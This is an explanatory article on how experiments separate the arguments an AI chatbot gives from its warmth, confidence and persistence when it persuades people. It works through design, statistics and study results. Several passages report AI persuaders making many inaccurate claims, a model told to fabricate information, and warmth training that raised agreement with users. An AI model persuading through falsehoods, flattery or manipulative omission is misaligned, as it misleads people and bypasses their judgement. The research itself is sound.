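# Separating argument content from relational delivery in experiments on AI persuasion

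## What is meant by argument content, relational delivery and persuasive effect

AI persuasion is the use of artificial intelligence to change what people believe or do, usually through a chatbot built on a large language model (a program trained on vast amounts of text to produce more of it). Researchers study it mainly through randomized experiments, in which participants state an opinion, chat with a system that argues for a position, and state their opinion again. Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026), in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, found that AI shifted political attitudes further than champion debaters and professional canvassers did. It is harder to tell how much of such a shift comes from the reasons a chatbot gives and how much comes from the way it treats the person while giving them.

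Suppose a chatbot has the task of winning support for a speed limit of 20 miles per hour in a town centre. It could write this:

> A limit of 20 miles per hour shortens stopping distances. A pedestrian hit at 20 is less likely to die than one hit at 30. Journeys through the centre take little longer, because queues and junctions already slow traffic.

Or it could write this:

> What a thoughtful question! I can tell how much you care about your neighbours. A limit of 20 miles per hour clearly shortens stopping distances. A pedestrian hit at 20 is definitely less likely to die than one hit at 30. Journeys through the centre take little longer, because queues and junctions already set the pace. I am completely sure of this, and I am here for you if anything still worries you.

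Both messages make the same three claims about speed limits, so if readers of the longer one end up more in favour, those claims alone can't explain the difference. The cause could be the praise, the certainty, the offer of support or the length, which is nearly double. The longer message might also persuade fewer people, since flattery puts some people on their guard. *Personalized to Persuade* (Yazan, Verberne and Situmeang, 2026) reports a comparison of this kind. An AI assistant argued against a panel of experts about flood barriers in a fictional city, using the same pre-written arguments for every participant. In the warm condition, it also opened by praising the question and added emojis.

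### Content and delivery

Argument content means the claims, evidence and reasoning in a message, regardless of who voices them or in what tone. Relational delivery means everything that signals how the speaker relates to the listener. The persuader is the speaker, who is trying to change a belief or an action, and the persuadee is the listener.

Four delivery factors recur in the experiments. Warmth is friendly, caring or praising language. Confidence is how certain the language sounds. Hedges such as "perhaps" lower it, boosters such as "clearly" raise it, and maximizers such as "completely" express total certainty. Persistence means continuing to persuade through more turns, renewed requests after a refusal, or further sessions on other days. Perceived devotion is the persuadee's belief that the AI cares about them in particular and is on their side. Unlike the other three, it is a state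 of the person, so it can't be determined from a transcript, since two people can receive the same warm message and only one may feel cared for.

Content and delivery are hard to separate cleanly. "This will probably save lives" and "this will certainly save lives" differ in confidence, but they also make different claims about the evidence. A persuader who continues for ten turns will normally add new arguments. A compliment can also serve as a premise, as in "you drive carefully already, so the limit wouldn't inconvenience you". An experiment has to change either content or delivery while holding the other constant, which is harder than classifying a message's features because a change in wording often affects both.

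### Measuring a persuasive effect

In the 2026 experiments on political attitudes, Hackenburg and colleagues asked each persuadee to answer three questions about a policy on a scale from 0 to 100, and averaged the answers. The software then randomly assigned the person to a persuader or to a control conversation, in which ChatGPT-4o chatted about a neutral, non-political topic. Afterwards the person answered the three questions again.

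Random assignment makes the groups alike on average, both in what they thought beforehand and in who they are. The control chat takes care of changes that would have happened anyway: people rarely give exactly the same number twice, and a few may feel more agreeable after any pleasant conversation. With both in place, the persuasive effect is a subtraction. Say that both groups start at an average of 48, that the persuader's group ends at 62, and that the control group ends at 50. Then

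persuasive effect = 62 − 50 = 12 percentage points (pp).

The persuader's group rose by 14 points, but 2 of those points came without any persuasion. In real data the groups' starting averages rarely match exactly, so researchers adjust for each person's first answer. Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025) made this adjustment across three experiments with 76,977 people in *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*.

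In the 2026 study, elite debaters had an effect of 8.3 pp, and AI exceeded them by 4.6 pp, for an effect of about 13 pp. These figures are shifts in an average, not shares of people converted. An effect of 12 pp could mean that everybody moved 12 points, or that a quarter of the group moved 48 points and the rest did not move. Conversions have to be counted separately. Among people who initially opposed the policy, 48% supported it after talking to the AI, compared with 24 to 34% after talking to a human, depending on the type of human persuader.

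Random assignment measures the effect of the conversation as a whole. If the persuader was well informed, fast, friendly and confident, the 12 points are the combined effect of all these traits. Measuring the effect of tone requires comparing two persuaders that differ only in tone and subtracting one effect from the other. If the effect is 14 percentage points with the warm persuader and 12 with the neutral one, warmth added 2 points.

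Asking people what moved them may not be an adequate substitute for the extra group, because someone who has just changed their mind may rate everything highly, including both the kindness and the evidence. In a fundraising experiment from the same 2026 study, persuadees rated their partner on 14 items covering seven ways of encouraging a donation, from stirring emotion to explaining what the money would achieve. They rated the AI above professional canvassers on all 14. Hackenburg and colleagues caution that such uniform ratings may partly reflect a general sense of having been convinced.

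### Two routes to persuasion

Social psychologists met the same difficulty decades before chatbots. By the 1970s they had many contradictory results. An expert speaker, for instance, sometimes increased agreement, sometimes made no difference and sometimes reduced it. In *The Elaboration Likelihood Model of Persuasion*, Petty and Cacioppo (1986) proposed that the outcome depends on how hard the audience is thinking. They call careful thought about information relevant to the issue "elaboration". People who have both the motivation and the ability to elaborate weigh the arguments. This is the central route. People who lack either one rely on cues that take less effort, such as an attractive speaker or a respected name. This is the peripheral route. The two routes are ends of a continuum, and most real cases lie between them.

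An earlier experiment shows the model at work. Petty, Cacioppo and Goldman (1981), in *Personal Involvement as a Determinant of Argument-Based Persuasion*, played 145 students a recording in favour of a compulsory final exam. They varied three things independently:

- The exam would arrive either next year, when it would affect the listeners, or in ten years, when it would not.
- The arguments were either strong (statistics and data) or weak (anecdotes and opinions), with eight in each version.
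- The report behind the recording came either from a commission chaired by a Princeton professor or from a class at a local high school.

When the exam would affect them, students who heard strong arguments ended up about 1.1 standard deviations more favourable to it than those who heard weak ones, while an expert source added only about 0.1. When the exam was ten years off, the effect of argument strength fell to about 0.3 and the effect of source expertise rose to about 0.7. Petty, Cacioppo and Schumann found the same pattern with magazine advertisements and celebrity endorsers in *Central and Peripheral Routes to Advertising Effectiveness*.

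In the 1981 experiment, a change meant to affect only the content also changed students' impression of the author. This result is less famous but matters just as much for separating content from delivery. On an 11-point scale, strong arguments raised students' rating of how qualified the author was by 2.7 points, while the prestigious label, which was designed to raise that rating, added only 1.1. The experimenters had picked their strong arguments from a pool that drew favourable thoughts in a pretest, so "strong" also describes an audience's reaction as much as any logical merit. Hustinx, van Enschot and Hoeken later objected in *Argument quality and persuasion in the Elaboration Likelihood Model* that this research had not distinguished how desirable a policy's effects are from how probable they are.

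Some features, most plainly the number of arguments, can persuade by either route. Chaiken (1980), in *Heuristic Versus Systematic Information Processing*, gave people two or six arguments from a likable or an unlikable communicator. People who expected to discuss the topic later were persuaded more by six arguments than by two, and the communicator's likability made no difference to them. This looks like careful weighing, but Petty and colleagues objected that a person who ignores what the arguments say can still notice that there are many of them, and may want to join the side with more. They therefore kept the count at eight in their own experiment. A 1984 finding by Petty and Cacioppo, reported in *Access to attitude relevant information in memory as a determinant of persuasion* (Wood, Kallgren and Priesler, 1985), gave the objection some support. People who seemed to rely on simple rules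 agreed more when given nine arguments than when given three.

The same ambiguity arises with chatbots. AI persuaders that make more fact-checkable claims tend to persuade more, but Hackenburg and colleagues say they cannot tell why from their 2026 data. Each claim may add a little persuasion, a longer list may be more likely to contain the one argument that suits the listener, or people may take the number of claims as a sign that the case is strong.

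The distinction between content and delivery is therefore not the same as the distinction between the central and peripheral routes. Petty and Cacioppo define an argument as any information that helps a person judge the merits by their own standards. In their example, a cigarette advertisement shows rugged scenery and a list of "20 reasons". The scenery is an argument to a teenage smoker who cares about image, while the list is a cue to a teenager who does not smoke, because it shows at a glance that there are many points in favour. Similarly, a chatbot's warmth is evidence for someone deciding whether to confide in it, but not for someone deciding about speed limits. In the model, a feature can also change how much a person thinks. Praise might make a reader slow down and consider the claims, in which case delivery works through content.

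The model predicts that opinions formed by careful thought fade more slowly than those formed from cues. Hackenburg and colleagues re-surveyed persuadees five to ten months after the conversation. The AI's effect had dropped from 12.9 to 1.9 pp and the human persuaders' from 7.3 to 0.4 pp. If the AI's long, instant messages had persuaded more because they left people no time to think, its effect should have faded faster than the humans' did, but it kept at least as large a share. This counts somewhat against an explanation based on cues alone, though the humans' remaining effect is too close to zero for a precise comparison.

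### Rational persuasion and manipulation

A second distinction is whether the influence respects the persuadee's judgement. In *LLM Persuasion Is in the Eye of the Evaluation*, Dementaviciute, Vaitonyte and De Bie (2026) divide persuasion into rational persuasion, which openly engages a person's reasoning through arguments and evidence, and manipulation, which covertly exploits it, for example by deception. This distinction differs from the one between content and delivery, because each of those can be used to persuade rationally or to manipulate.

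A false statistic counts as content because the reader weighs it as evidence and reaches a false conclusion through sound reasoning. People also seem bad at noticing false claims. In the 2026 conversations, the share of a persuader's claims that were inaccurate had almost no correlation (r = 0.05) with the persuadee's sense that the partner had lied or made things up.

A speaker can also manipulate someone with true statements. In *Is Rational Manipulation Permissible?*, the philosopher Breakey (2023) imagines Anna and Bob discussing abortion. Anna gives Bob accurate, relevant reasons for her view but deliberately leaves out some facts about fetal development because she thinks they would lead him to the wrong conclusion. Breakey calls this manipulation, provided that Bob has no compelling reason to expect the omission, because Anna is controlling what information he can reason about. The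 charge does not apply to a persuader who is short of time and leads with the best points.

Delivery can influence people without manipulating them. A nurse who gently explains a vaccine to a frightened patient is being kind, and the kindness probably helps, but few people would call this manipulation. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics of Manipulation* (2018) lists everyday manipulative tactics that involve content, such as exaggerating the advantages of a choice, and others that involve delivery, such as charm and continual nagging. The entry also warns against treating every influence other than rational persuasion and coercion as manipulation. Anyone who did so, and who also held that manipulation is always wrong, would have to conclude that the nurse acted wrongly.

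The definition from Dementaviciute and colleagues fits deception well, but the word "covertly" makes it a poor fit for persistence. A persuader who nags, repeating a request after every refusal, hides nothing. The encyclopedia gives nagging and guilt trips as examples that are hard to cover with a definition based on hidden influence.

### Why the separation matters for risk

Two models could have the same persuasive effect of 12 percentage points for different reasons. Suppose Model A loses most of its effect when researchers forbid it to cite facts, while Model B is just as persuasive without facts but loses its effect when researchers flatten its tone. Fact-checking can address the main concern about Model A, which is whether its facts are true, but it would not help with Model B, whose statements may all be accurate already. Model B's effect might also be larger on someone who has confided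 in it for months than on a stranger in a paid survey, so a single test conversation could understate the danger.

The 12 percentage points might also come from how the test was set up. If a model persuades only because the chat window lets it send 300 words in an instant, a limit on message length would remove the effect without changing the model. Developers already test for manipulation before they release a model, and the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI lists harmful manipulation among the risks that providers of the most capable models commit to assessing. Developers can't tell from the 12-point total whether to correct the model's facts, change its manner or redesign the chat window.

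## How to vary delivery while the argument stays the same

Experimenters can try to change a chatbot's delivery without changing its argument in several ways. Each method varies one part of the conversation and tries to hold another fixed, but also changes some feature that should have stayed the same.

### Scripts and tone instructions

The tightest control comes from writing the arguments in advance, as Yazan and colleagues did for their flood-barrier experiment. Every assistant also followed the same answer template. The experimenters separately varied warmth and tailoring, meaning whether the assistant explained the arguments through the participant's own job, studies or hobbies. GPT-5.4 worded each answer from this script, and the wording differed between conditions in unplanned ways. Tailored answers were about 21 words longer (roughly 119 versus 98). Warm answers were no longer than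 neutral ones but were easier to read. Without tailoring, warm answers scored 34 and neutral ones 26 on the Flesch reading-ease scale, where higher means easier. The bullet points containing the arguments were also easier to read in warm answers, so the added greeting can't fully explain the difference.

When Yazan and colleagues controlled for length and readability, the separate effects of warmth and tailoring were no longer statistically significant. Readability may have produced those effects, or readability and tone may have been too closely correlated for any statistical model to separate their effects. Within each group, people who received longer or more readable answers were not detectably more persuaded, which slightly favours the second explanation.

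A looser design lets the model write everything and changes only a line in the system prompt, the standing instructions that an operator gives a model. *Persuasive or Neutral* (2025) reports a field experiment on a travel-planning service, where 282 users chatted with the assistant. One group's assistant was told to be positive and enthusiastic, act as "a charming hotel concierge" and use emojis. Another's was told to be neutral and expressionless, and a third group's had no tone instruction. The model and the rest of the prompt stayed constant. This is much like how companies set a chatbot's manner, but it doesn't hold the facts constant, since an enthusiastic assistant may recommend different hotels. People also expect a concierge to know the area, so the persona raises the assistant's apparent expertise along with its warmth.

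In a 2026 *Nature* paper cited by Yazan and colleagues, Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher found that training a model to be warm can also make it less accurate and more inclined to agree with the user.

Matching replies on length, the most obvious feature, does not guarantee that they match on others. In *Sensed but Not Told* (2026), a chatbot argued with people in Mandarin, and in one condition it adapted to their physiological signals. Its replies were about equally long in both conditions, but 92% contained a question when it lacked the signals and only 68% did when it had them. Comparing word counts would not have shown this shift from asking to asserting.

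### Crossing tone with content

An experiment with a single script shows only what warmth adds to that script, and warmth might add more to a weaker argument than to a stronger one. A factorial design tests this by randomizing both argument and tone at once. Two arguments and two tones make four groups, or cells. The persuasive effects below, in percentage points, are invented.

| | Neutral tone | Warm tone | Added by warmth |
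|---|---|---|---|
| Weak argument | 4 | 9 | 5 |
| Strong argument | 10 | 12 | 2 |
| Added by the strong argument | 6 | 3 | |

The strong argument adds 4.5 points averaged over the two tones, and warmth adds 3.5 points averaged over the two arguments. These averages are the main effects. The interaction is the strong argument's effect in the warm tone (3 points) minus its effect in the neutral tone (6 points), or −3 points.

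The strong, warm persuader beats the weak, neutral one by 8 points. Suppose a regulator asks how much of that difference is due to content. If we improve the argument first and then warm the tone, content accounts for 6 of the 8 points (75%). If we warm the tone first, content accounts for only 3 (38%). Both calculations are correct, and the choice of order is arbitrary. Content has a single share only when the effects of argument and tone do not interact.

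Finding out whether it is zero takes many people. Let each cell contain n people, and let s be the standard deviation of their attitude changes, a measure of how widely individuals vary. Each cell's average then has a variance of s²/n. A main effect takes the mean of two cells and subtracts the mean of the other two, so each cell enters with a weight of one half:

variance of a main effect = 4 × (½)² × s²/n = s²/n, so its standard error is s/√n.

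The interaction adds and subtracts all four cell averages at full weight:

variance of the interaction = 4 × s²/n, so its standard error is 2s/√n.

The flood-barrier trial fits the formula well. It had about 100 people per cell and a standard deviation of about 24, which implies standard errors of 2.4 points for warmth's average effect and 4.8 points for the interaction. The 95% confidence intervals should therefore be about ±4.7 and ±9.4 points, and Yazan and colleagues report ±4.6 and ±9.4.

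Interactions also tend to be smaller than main effects. An interaction half as large as a main effect has half the signal and twice the noise, so its signal-to-noise ratio is a quarter of the main effect's. Because that ratio grows with the square root of the sample size, detecting the interaction with the same power takes 4² = 16 times as many people. With s = 24, an 80% chance of detecting a main effect of 4.5 points requires about 900 people (220 per cell), while an interaction of 2.25 points requires more than 14,000. A trial with a few hundred participants could therefore miss a sizeable interaction between warmth and content.

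### Removing an ingredient or capping the output

An ablation removes one element from a complete persuader, for instance by telling a chatbot to argue without factual evidence. The rest of the instructions stay fixed, but the model replaces the evidence with something else, perhaps anecdotes or moral appeals, so the experiment ends up comparing facts with whatever replaced them.

In *Causal Inference with Latent Treatments*, Fong and Grimmer (2023) randomized the arguments that accompanied the one they were studying. They assembled short texts in favour of US support for protesters in Hong Kong from seven kinds of argument, such as the protesters' bravery or the security threat from China. The kind they were studying was a reminder of past American commitments. Texts with the reminder contained one or two other arguments, and texts without it contained two or three, so the reminder did not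 always replace the same argument.

Ablations have the same problem as shares. In the invented table, removing the strong argument from the strong, warm persuader lowers the effect by 3 points, and removing the warmth lowers it by 2. Removing both lowers it by 8 points, not 5. An ingredient can therefore look unnecessary in an ablation because another one makes up for its absence.

A cap on message length or writing speed restricts the persuader's delivery without changing the model, the goal or the topic. Hackenburg and colleagues did this when they held an AI to the message length and writing speed of human debaters. A length cap also changes the content, because a 50-word reply has room for fewer claims than a 300-word one. If both length and speed are capped at once, researchers can't tell which one mattered. Slower replies also give the persuadee time to think or get bored.

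### Changing only the label

An experimenter can keep both content and tone fixed by changing only what people believe about the speaker. In *Labeling Messages as AI-Generated Does Not Reduce Their Persuasive Effects*, Gallegos, Shani and colleagues (2025) showed 1,601 Americans a message about one of four policies. The text for each policy was the same whether the label named an expert AI model, named a human policy expert, or was absent. The messages raised support by 9.7 points on average. They raised it 1.0 point less with the AI label than with the human one, with a confidence interval from 2.9 points less to 0.8 points more, so any penalty for being an AI was small.

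In a live chat, a label can change what the persuadee writes, which is half of the conversation. In *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots*, Rauchfleisch and Jungherr (2026) had 1,500 British adults talk to the same persuasive chatbot, whose server never received information about which group a person was in. Attitudes shifted by 12.6 points with no label, by 13.1 with a prominent AI label, and by 6.3 when people also saw the chatbot's persuasive instructions. People who had seen the instructions argued back more and wrote slightly more messages. They also rated the chatbot 5 points colder on a 100-point scale than people who had seen only the AI label, although nobody had changed the chatbot's tone. A single card disclosed the chatbot's goal, its method and an order to conceal the goal, so the experiment can't show which of these made people wary.

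Results from this design also depend on which outcome is measured. In *Label Over Logic* (2026), people judged comments containing faulty reasoning and trusted those labelled as AI-written less than those labelled as written by a human with AI help. A label can lower a text's ratings without making it less persuasive, which is a good reason to measure attitudes directly.

### Steering the model from inside

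A language model represents text internally as long lists of numbers, called activations. Researchers can find a direction in those numbers that corresponds to a trait and push the model along it while it writes:

new activations = original activations + λ × steering vector.

The multiplier λ controls how strongly the model expresses the trait. Kirk, Davidson and colleagues (2025), in *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*, varied λ to make five versions of one model, from cold and formal to strongly relationship-seeking. In a calibration study with 297 people, relationship-seeking rose in proportion to λ, and the text stayed coherent. Steering gives finer control than a written instruction, and users find it harder to override. However, it doesn't hold the argument constant, because the steered model still generates the content as well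 as the style. The vector also combined humour, simulated emotion and self-disclosure, so a result applies to the combination rather than to any one of them.

In *Causal Effect Estimation with Latent Textual Treatments*, Feldman, Venugopal and colleagues (2026) steer with smaller units, the features found by a sparse autoencoder. This is a second network that breaks activations into thousands of features, few of which are active at any moment. They write that even this steering is "rarely 'surgical'" and disturbs related features.

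Researchers can try to correct for the disturbance by summarizing each text numerically and comparing only texts with similar summaries. But a detailed summary reveals whether a text was steered, so no steered text has an unsteered counterpart. Using a cruder summary preserves counterparts but misses some of the side effects. Feldman and colleagues instead remove the information about the steered feature from a detailed summary before comparing texts. In simulations where they set the true effect themselves, this produced estimates much closer to it than using the full summary did. They have not yet tried the method on real readers' responses.

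### A warm tone changes beliefs about competence

Even when the text is perfectly controlled, changing one detail can also change what readers assume about others. Dafoe, Zhang and Caughey (2018), in *Information Equivalence in Survey Experiments*, asked 3,080 Americans about using force against an unnamed country that was developing nuclear weapons. Some read that the country was a democracy, others that it was not. The experimenters wanted to isolate the effect of democracy, but those who read "democracy" also thought the country more likely to be rich, mostly Christian, mostly white and already allied with the United States. With the basic wording, the two groups differed on every background belief measured.

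Two versions of a text are information equivalent if they leave the reader's background beliefs the same. If B is what person i believes about everything except the factor of interest, and Z is the version that the person reads, the condition is

B(Z = 1) = B(Z = 0) for every person i.

Random assignment can't guarantee this. It makes the groups alike before they read, and the text then makes them different.

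A warm chatbot raises the same problem. "Great question!" and a smiling emoji may suggest kindness, but they may also suggest a salesman or someone who doesn't know much about flood barriers. If the warm version persuades less, lost credibility could be the reason, and the same friendliness might have helped a speaker with proven expertise. Dafoe and colleagues recommend placebo tests, which are questions about beliefs that the manipulation should not change. A study of tone could ask how well informed the assistant seemed. Yazan and colleagues asked a similar question, whether the assistant was honest and unbiased. The neutral, untailored assistant scored 5.1 out of 7 and the other three about 4.8. Chance could easily produce that difference with groups of 100, but groups that small can't rule out a small loss of credibility.

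Dafoe and colleagues also tried three ways to prevent the problem. Asking people to treat the scenario as abstract had no visible effect. Specifying background details, such as trade and alliances, helped with those details and closely related ones but not with others. A story in which chance decided whether democracy survived worked best. In it, an assassin's bullet either killed a president and the army took over, or it hit nothing vital and the country stayed democratic. Readers of that story had much less reason to infer that the country was rich or Christian.

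Stating the same credentials for both chatbots seems worth doing, since it could help keep tone from changing how competent participants think each one is. Telling participants that the assistant's tone was chosen by coin toss, however, could defeat the purpose. Warmth may persuade because people take it as a sign that the speaker is well disposed towards them, and a randomly chosen tone is not a sign of that. An experimenter therefore has to decide in advance which beliefs belong to the treatment. Beliefs about the AI's competence are a side effect, but the belief that it cares is arguably part of what relational delivery means.

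### Features that nobody meant to vary

Fong and Grimmer describe a problem that arises before readers infer anything from a text. Experimenters want to measure the effect of a property such as negativity or warmth, but they can only assign whole texts. They can change this property, called a latent treatment, only by rewriting the text, and the rewrite may also change other, unmeasured latent treatments.

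In their invented example, negative political ads reduce turnout by 8 points on average. Ads about policy draw higher turnout than other ads, and they make up a quarter of the negative ads but two-thirds of the rest. If researchers randomly assign the ads to voters and compare the two groups, negative ads appear to reduce turnout by 10.7 points. The extra 2.7 points arise because randomization balances the voters but not the content of the ads, and a smaller share of the negative ads are about policy.

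Fong and Grimmer reviewed 51 articles with text-based treatments in two leading political science journals. Of the 29 survey experiments among them, two-thirds had a treatment whose effect might be due to another feature of the text, and 97% used a single text per condition. With a single text, even an unconfounded result may hold only for that wording.

Persuasion experiments with chatbots also have difficulty separating the effect of an argument from the effect of its delivery. In *The AI's Poker Face*, Frantzi, Hogan and colleagues (2026) had 616 people talk aloud with a model that argued for feminism, argued against it or took no side. The model changed people's views more when it argued in favour, but it also managed those conversations differently, so either its arguments or its conduct could explain the difference.

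Fong and Grimmer's remedy is to write many versions of each treatment. They used 100 wordings of the reminder about American commitments, and 555,660 different texts were possible in all. The reminder raised support for helping the protesters by 5.2 points on a 100-point scale in 2019 and by 2.7 points in a repeat a year later. Many, but not all, versions of the reminder mentioned dates from decades ago, which could have made the commitment sound more solemn. Because the versions differed in this way, Fong and Grimmer could adjust for dates without a new experiment, and the estimates fell only slightly, to 4.7 and 2.5 points.

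A chatbot can generate any number of versions, but averaging over them removes only random differences in wording. If an instruction to be warm regularly leads a model to cite fewer statistics, averaging over ten thousand warm conversations will not remove that difference. Imai and Nakamura (2026), in *Causal Inference with Generative Artificial Intelligence*, stress that generating the texts with a language model does not in itself remove this bias, because the model has learned which ideas go together.

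One proposed method uses a model's internal representations to control for differences between texts other than the treatment. An open model writes the texts, and the researchers save its internal representation of each one. A second network learns to extract from these representations the features, other than the treatment, that affect readers' responses. The researchers then compare texts that are alike in those features. On simulated responses to candidates' biographies, this method gave more accurate estimates than earlier ones. It can't be applied to closed commercial models, such as the GPT models in the trials above, unless an open model first reproduces their texts.

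The method assumes separability, meaning that the treatment can be changed without changing the other features. This is plausible for a candidate's military service, and probably for emojis. It is doubtful for confidence, because replacing "probably" with "certainly" also changes the claim. If no two texts can differ in certainty and still make the same claim, adjustment cannot isolate the effect of confidence.

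### What manipulation checks can show

In a manipulation check, participants report whether they noticed the intended difference. *Standards for Experimental Research* (2021) gives message length as an example of a treatment that doesn't need one, because a message with twice as many words is longer whether or not anybody notices. Warmth does need a check because it partly depends on how the reader takes it.

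In the flood-barrier trial, participants rated the warm assistants 5.4 out of 7 for warmth and the neutral ones 4.5. The manipulation check succeeded, but the neutral rating was above the midpoint of the scale, so the trial compared warm assistants with fairly warm ones. Tailoring also affected the ratings, raising the neutral assistants' warmth from 4.2 to 4.7, about half of the overall gap between warm and neutral. A warmth question can show that perceived warmth changed, but not whether anything else changed with it.

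A manipulation check can also succeed when people learned nothing new from the treatment. In Rauchfleisch and Jungherr's experiment, 97.8% of those who saw the AI label remembered it. But in every group, including the one without a label, 98 to 99% said they had been talking to an AI. The recall rate shows that people saw the label, but the label could hardly have changed what they believed about whom they were talking to.

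Aronow, Baron and Pinson (2019), in *A Note on Dropping Experimental Subjects who Fail a Manipulation Check*, urge extreme caution about dropping participants who fail the check, because the treatment can affect who fails. Gallegos and colleagues had planned an analysis that dropped such participants. It removed 74 people who doubted the human label but only 29 who doubted the AI label, and the AI label's disadvantage grew from 1.0 to 1.8 points, close to statistical significance. People who doubt that a human expert wrote a message may be suspicious and hard to persuade, and similar people in the AI group stayed in because they readily believed the AI label. Attention checks before the treatment avoid this problem, because the treatment can't yet have influenced who fails them.

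### Mediation analysis after the fact

The weakest design randomizes only the tone. Researchers ask people afterwards how much they trusted the chatbot, then calculate how much of the tone's effect went through trust. In the simplest version, if warmth raises trust by 0.5 points on a 7-point scale, and people who report one more point of trust shift 4 percentage points further, the indirect effect through trust is 0.5 × 4 = 2 percentage points.

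Random assignment supports the 0.5 but not the 4, because trust was not randomly assigned. In the flood-barrier trial, agreeable people, conscientious people and frequent chatbot users all reported more trust in the assistant, after adjusting for its tone. If some such trait also makes people easier to persuade, trust and persuasion will rise together even if neither causes the other. The analysis can adjust only for traits the researchers measured. Yazan and colleagues also measured trust after the decision, and they warn that this can't establish trust as a mechanism, because being persuaded may itself have raised it.

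Counting features in transcripts has a similar weakness. With fixed texts, an experimenter can randomize the number of claims by assigning different texts to different readers. In a live chat, a persuadee who keeps asking for evidence will receive more claims. If people who do this are also more open to changing their minds, the number of claims will correlate with persuasion even if the claims contribute nothing to it. Ablations and caps avoid this problem by randomizing the feature itself. Experimenters can't randomize trust or perceived devotion in the same way, because they can only assign the cues that encourage those feelings.

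## Facts, number of claims and argument quality

One of the largest sets of experiments on AI persuasion compared strategies directly and found that an instruction to give facts and evidence was the most successful. In the levers study, published in *Science* in December 2025, Hackenburg and colleagues collected 76,977 responses from 42,357 British adults. The three experiments covered 707 political issues and 19 language models. Conversations could run from two to ten turns and averaged seven turns and nine minutes.

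For each conversation, the software randomly chose one of eight strategies and added it to the model's instructions. The basic strategy was just to be as persuasive as possible, while the information strategy was to give plenty of facts and evidence. The next four were to tell stories, to point out that similar people agree, to tie the policy to the listener's own moral values (moral reframing), and to draw out the listener's views before arguing (deep canvassing). The seventh used techniques from UK Parliament debates, and the eighth described all the others and let the model choose.

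The information instruction had an effect of 10.60 percentage points, compared with 8.34 for the basic instruction, making it 27% more persuasive. The next-best strategy beat the basic instruction by only 1.37 points. Moral reframing and deep canvassing did significantly worse than the basic instruction, although both start from what the listener thinks. Hackenburg and colleagues limit this finding to language models. People may perceive an AI as less empathetic than a human canvasser, and the same techniques might work better coming from a person.

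To find out why information worked, the researchers had GPT-4o list every fact-checkable claim in the conversations, 466,769 in total. Two professional fact-checkers counted the claims in 198 of the messages, and their counts correlated with GPT-4o's at 0.87. Strategies that produced more claims also persuaded more (r = 0.77), but this correlation is very uncertain, with an interval from 0.09 to 0.99, because it is based on only eight strategies. Each additional claim was associated with about 0.30 points more persuasion (95% interval 0.23 to 0.38).

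### Why the slope is not the effect of a claim

The software randomized the strategy but not the number of claims. An instruction to give evidence can also make a chatbot sound more expert, write at greater length and ask fewer questions. Deep canvassing changes content as well as delivery, because a model that spends its first turns listening has fewer turns left for claims.

Suppose each additional claim really adds β points. Let U be some other feature that varies with the strategy, such as how expert the chatbot sounds. Each unit of U adds γ points, and U rises by δ units with each additional claim. A comparison of strategies then gives

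measured slope = β + γδ.

If each claim raises apparent expertise by 0.5 units, and each unit adds 0.4 points, then expertise contributes 0.20 of the 0.30 points per claim, and the claim itself adds only 0.10. These values of γ and δ are invented, but the design does not rule them out.

Another result from the study gives a rough check on the slope of 0.30 points per claim. Hackenburg and colleagues trained a reward model to predict which reply would shift a person's opinion most. At each turn the persuader drafted at least 12 replies, and the reward model picked one. This made two open models 2.32 points more persuasive, but they made only 1.15 more claims per conversation. At that slope, the extra claims should have added about 0.35 points, or 15% of the gain. Either each claim had a much larger effect in those conversations, or the reward model was selecting for something other than the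 number of claims. It may have picked better arguments or a better manner, and the published results can't distinguish the two.

The number of claims accounts for large differences in persuasion better than small ones. The study estimated that an AI with the best combination of model, strategy, training and tailoring would have an effect of 15.9 points, compared with 9.4 across all conditions, and would make 22.5 claims per conversation instead of 5.6. Multiplying the 16.9 additional claims by the slope of 0.30 points per claim gives 5.1 points, most of the 6.5-point difference. Across all conditions, the number of claims accounted for 44% of the variation in persuasive effects that the conditions could explain, and for 75% among models that had only their developers' own training. These percentages measure correlation, so they are ambiguous in the same way as the slope.

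The main figures in Hackenburg and colleagues' July 2025 preprint differ only slightly from those in the later version. In the preprint, the correlation was 0.76, and the most persuasive combination produced 22.1 claims. Its effect on people who initially disagreed was 26.5 points, compared with 26.1 in the later version.

Newer models may make more claims even with the same instructions. Rauchfleisch and Jungherr reused a persuasion prompt and 60 of the issues from the levers study, and their chatbot made 2.01 claims per message, compared with an average of 0.70 in the levers study. They think the newer model is the most obvious explanation, but the levers average also includes small models and strategies that discourage facts.

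### Persuasive settings and false claims

A version of GPT-4o with web search scored each claim's accuracy from 0 to 100, and its scores correlated at 0.84 with the professional fact-checkers' scores. Overall, 81% of the claims scored above 50, which counted as accurate, but the share was lower in the most persuasive settings. Under the information instruction, 62% of claims by the March 2025 version of GPT-4o were accurate, compared with 78% under the other strategies. For GPT-4.5, the share fell from 70% to 56% in one experiment and from 82% to 72% in another. With the most persuasive combination of settings, 30% of claims were inaccurate, compared with 16% on average.

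Under the information instruction, the March version of GPT-4o made more accurate claims, although a smaller share of its claims were accurate. It made more than 25 claims per conversation, so roughly 15 were accurate and 10 were not. Under the other strategies it made fewer than 10, of which at most 8 were accurate and about 2 were not. Persuadees therefore received more true and more false information under the information instruction, and either could have persuaded them.

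To test whether falsehoods were responsible for the persuasive effect, Hackenburg and colleagues told one model, Llama 3.1 405B, to use fabricated information. Compared with the ordinary information instruction, this raised the share of inaccurate claims by 2.5 percentage points. The persuasive effect was 0.7 points lower, which could easily be due to chance (p = 0.157). The p-value implies a 95% interval from about 1.7 points lower to 0.3 points higher, so the instruction to fabricate can't have helped much.

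However, the instruction barely changed how often the model made false claims. The share of false claims rose by 2.5 percentage points, which at 20 claims per conversation is one more false claim every two conversations. The experiment shows that asking this model to lie was not a useful persuasion technique, but it does not show that lies fail to persuade. A persuader that invented a decisive statistic in every conversation might do considerably better.

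In the levers study, conditions with more inaccurate claims were not more persuasive once the analysis accounted for the total number of claims, which also counts against a special advantage for false claims. In the 2026 contest with human experts, Hackenburg and colleagues found that the number of accurate claims predicted persuasion less well than the total number did. If people were discounting the false claims, the number of accurate ones should have been the better predictor. False claims seem to persuade about as well as true ones, probably because few people can tell them apart during a chat.

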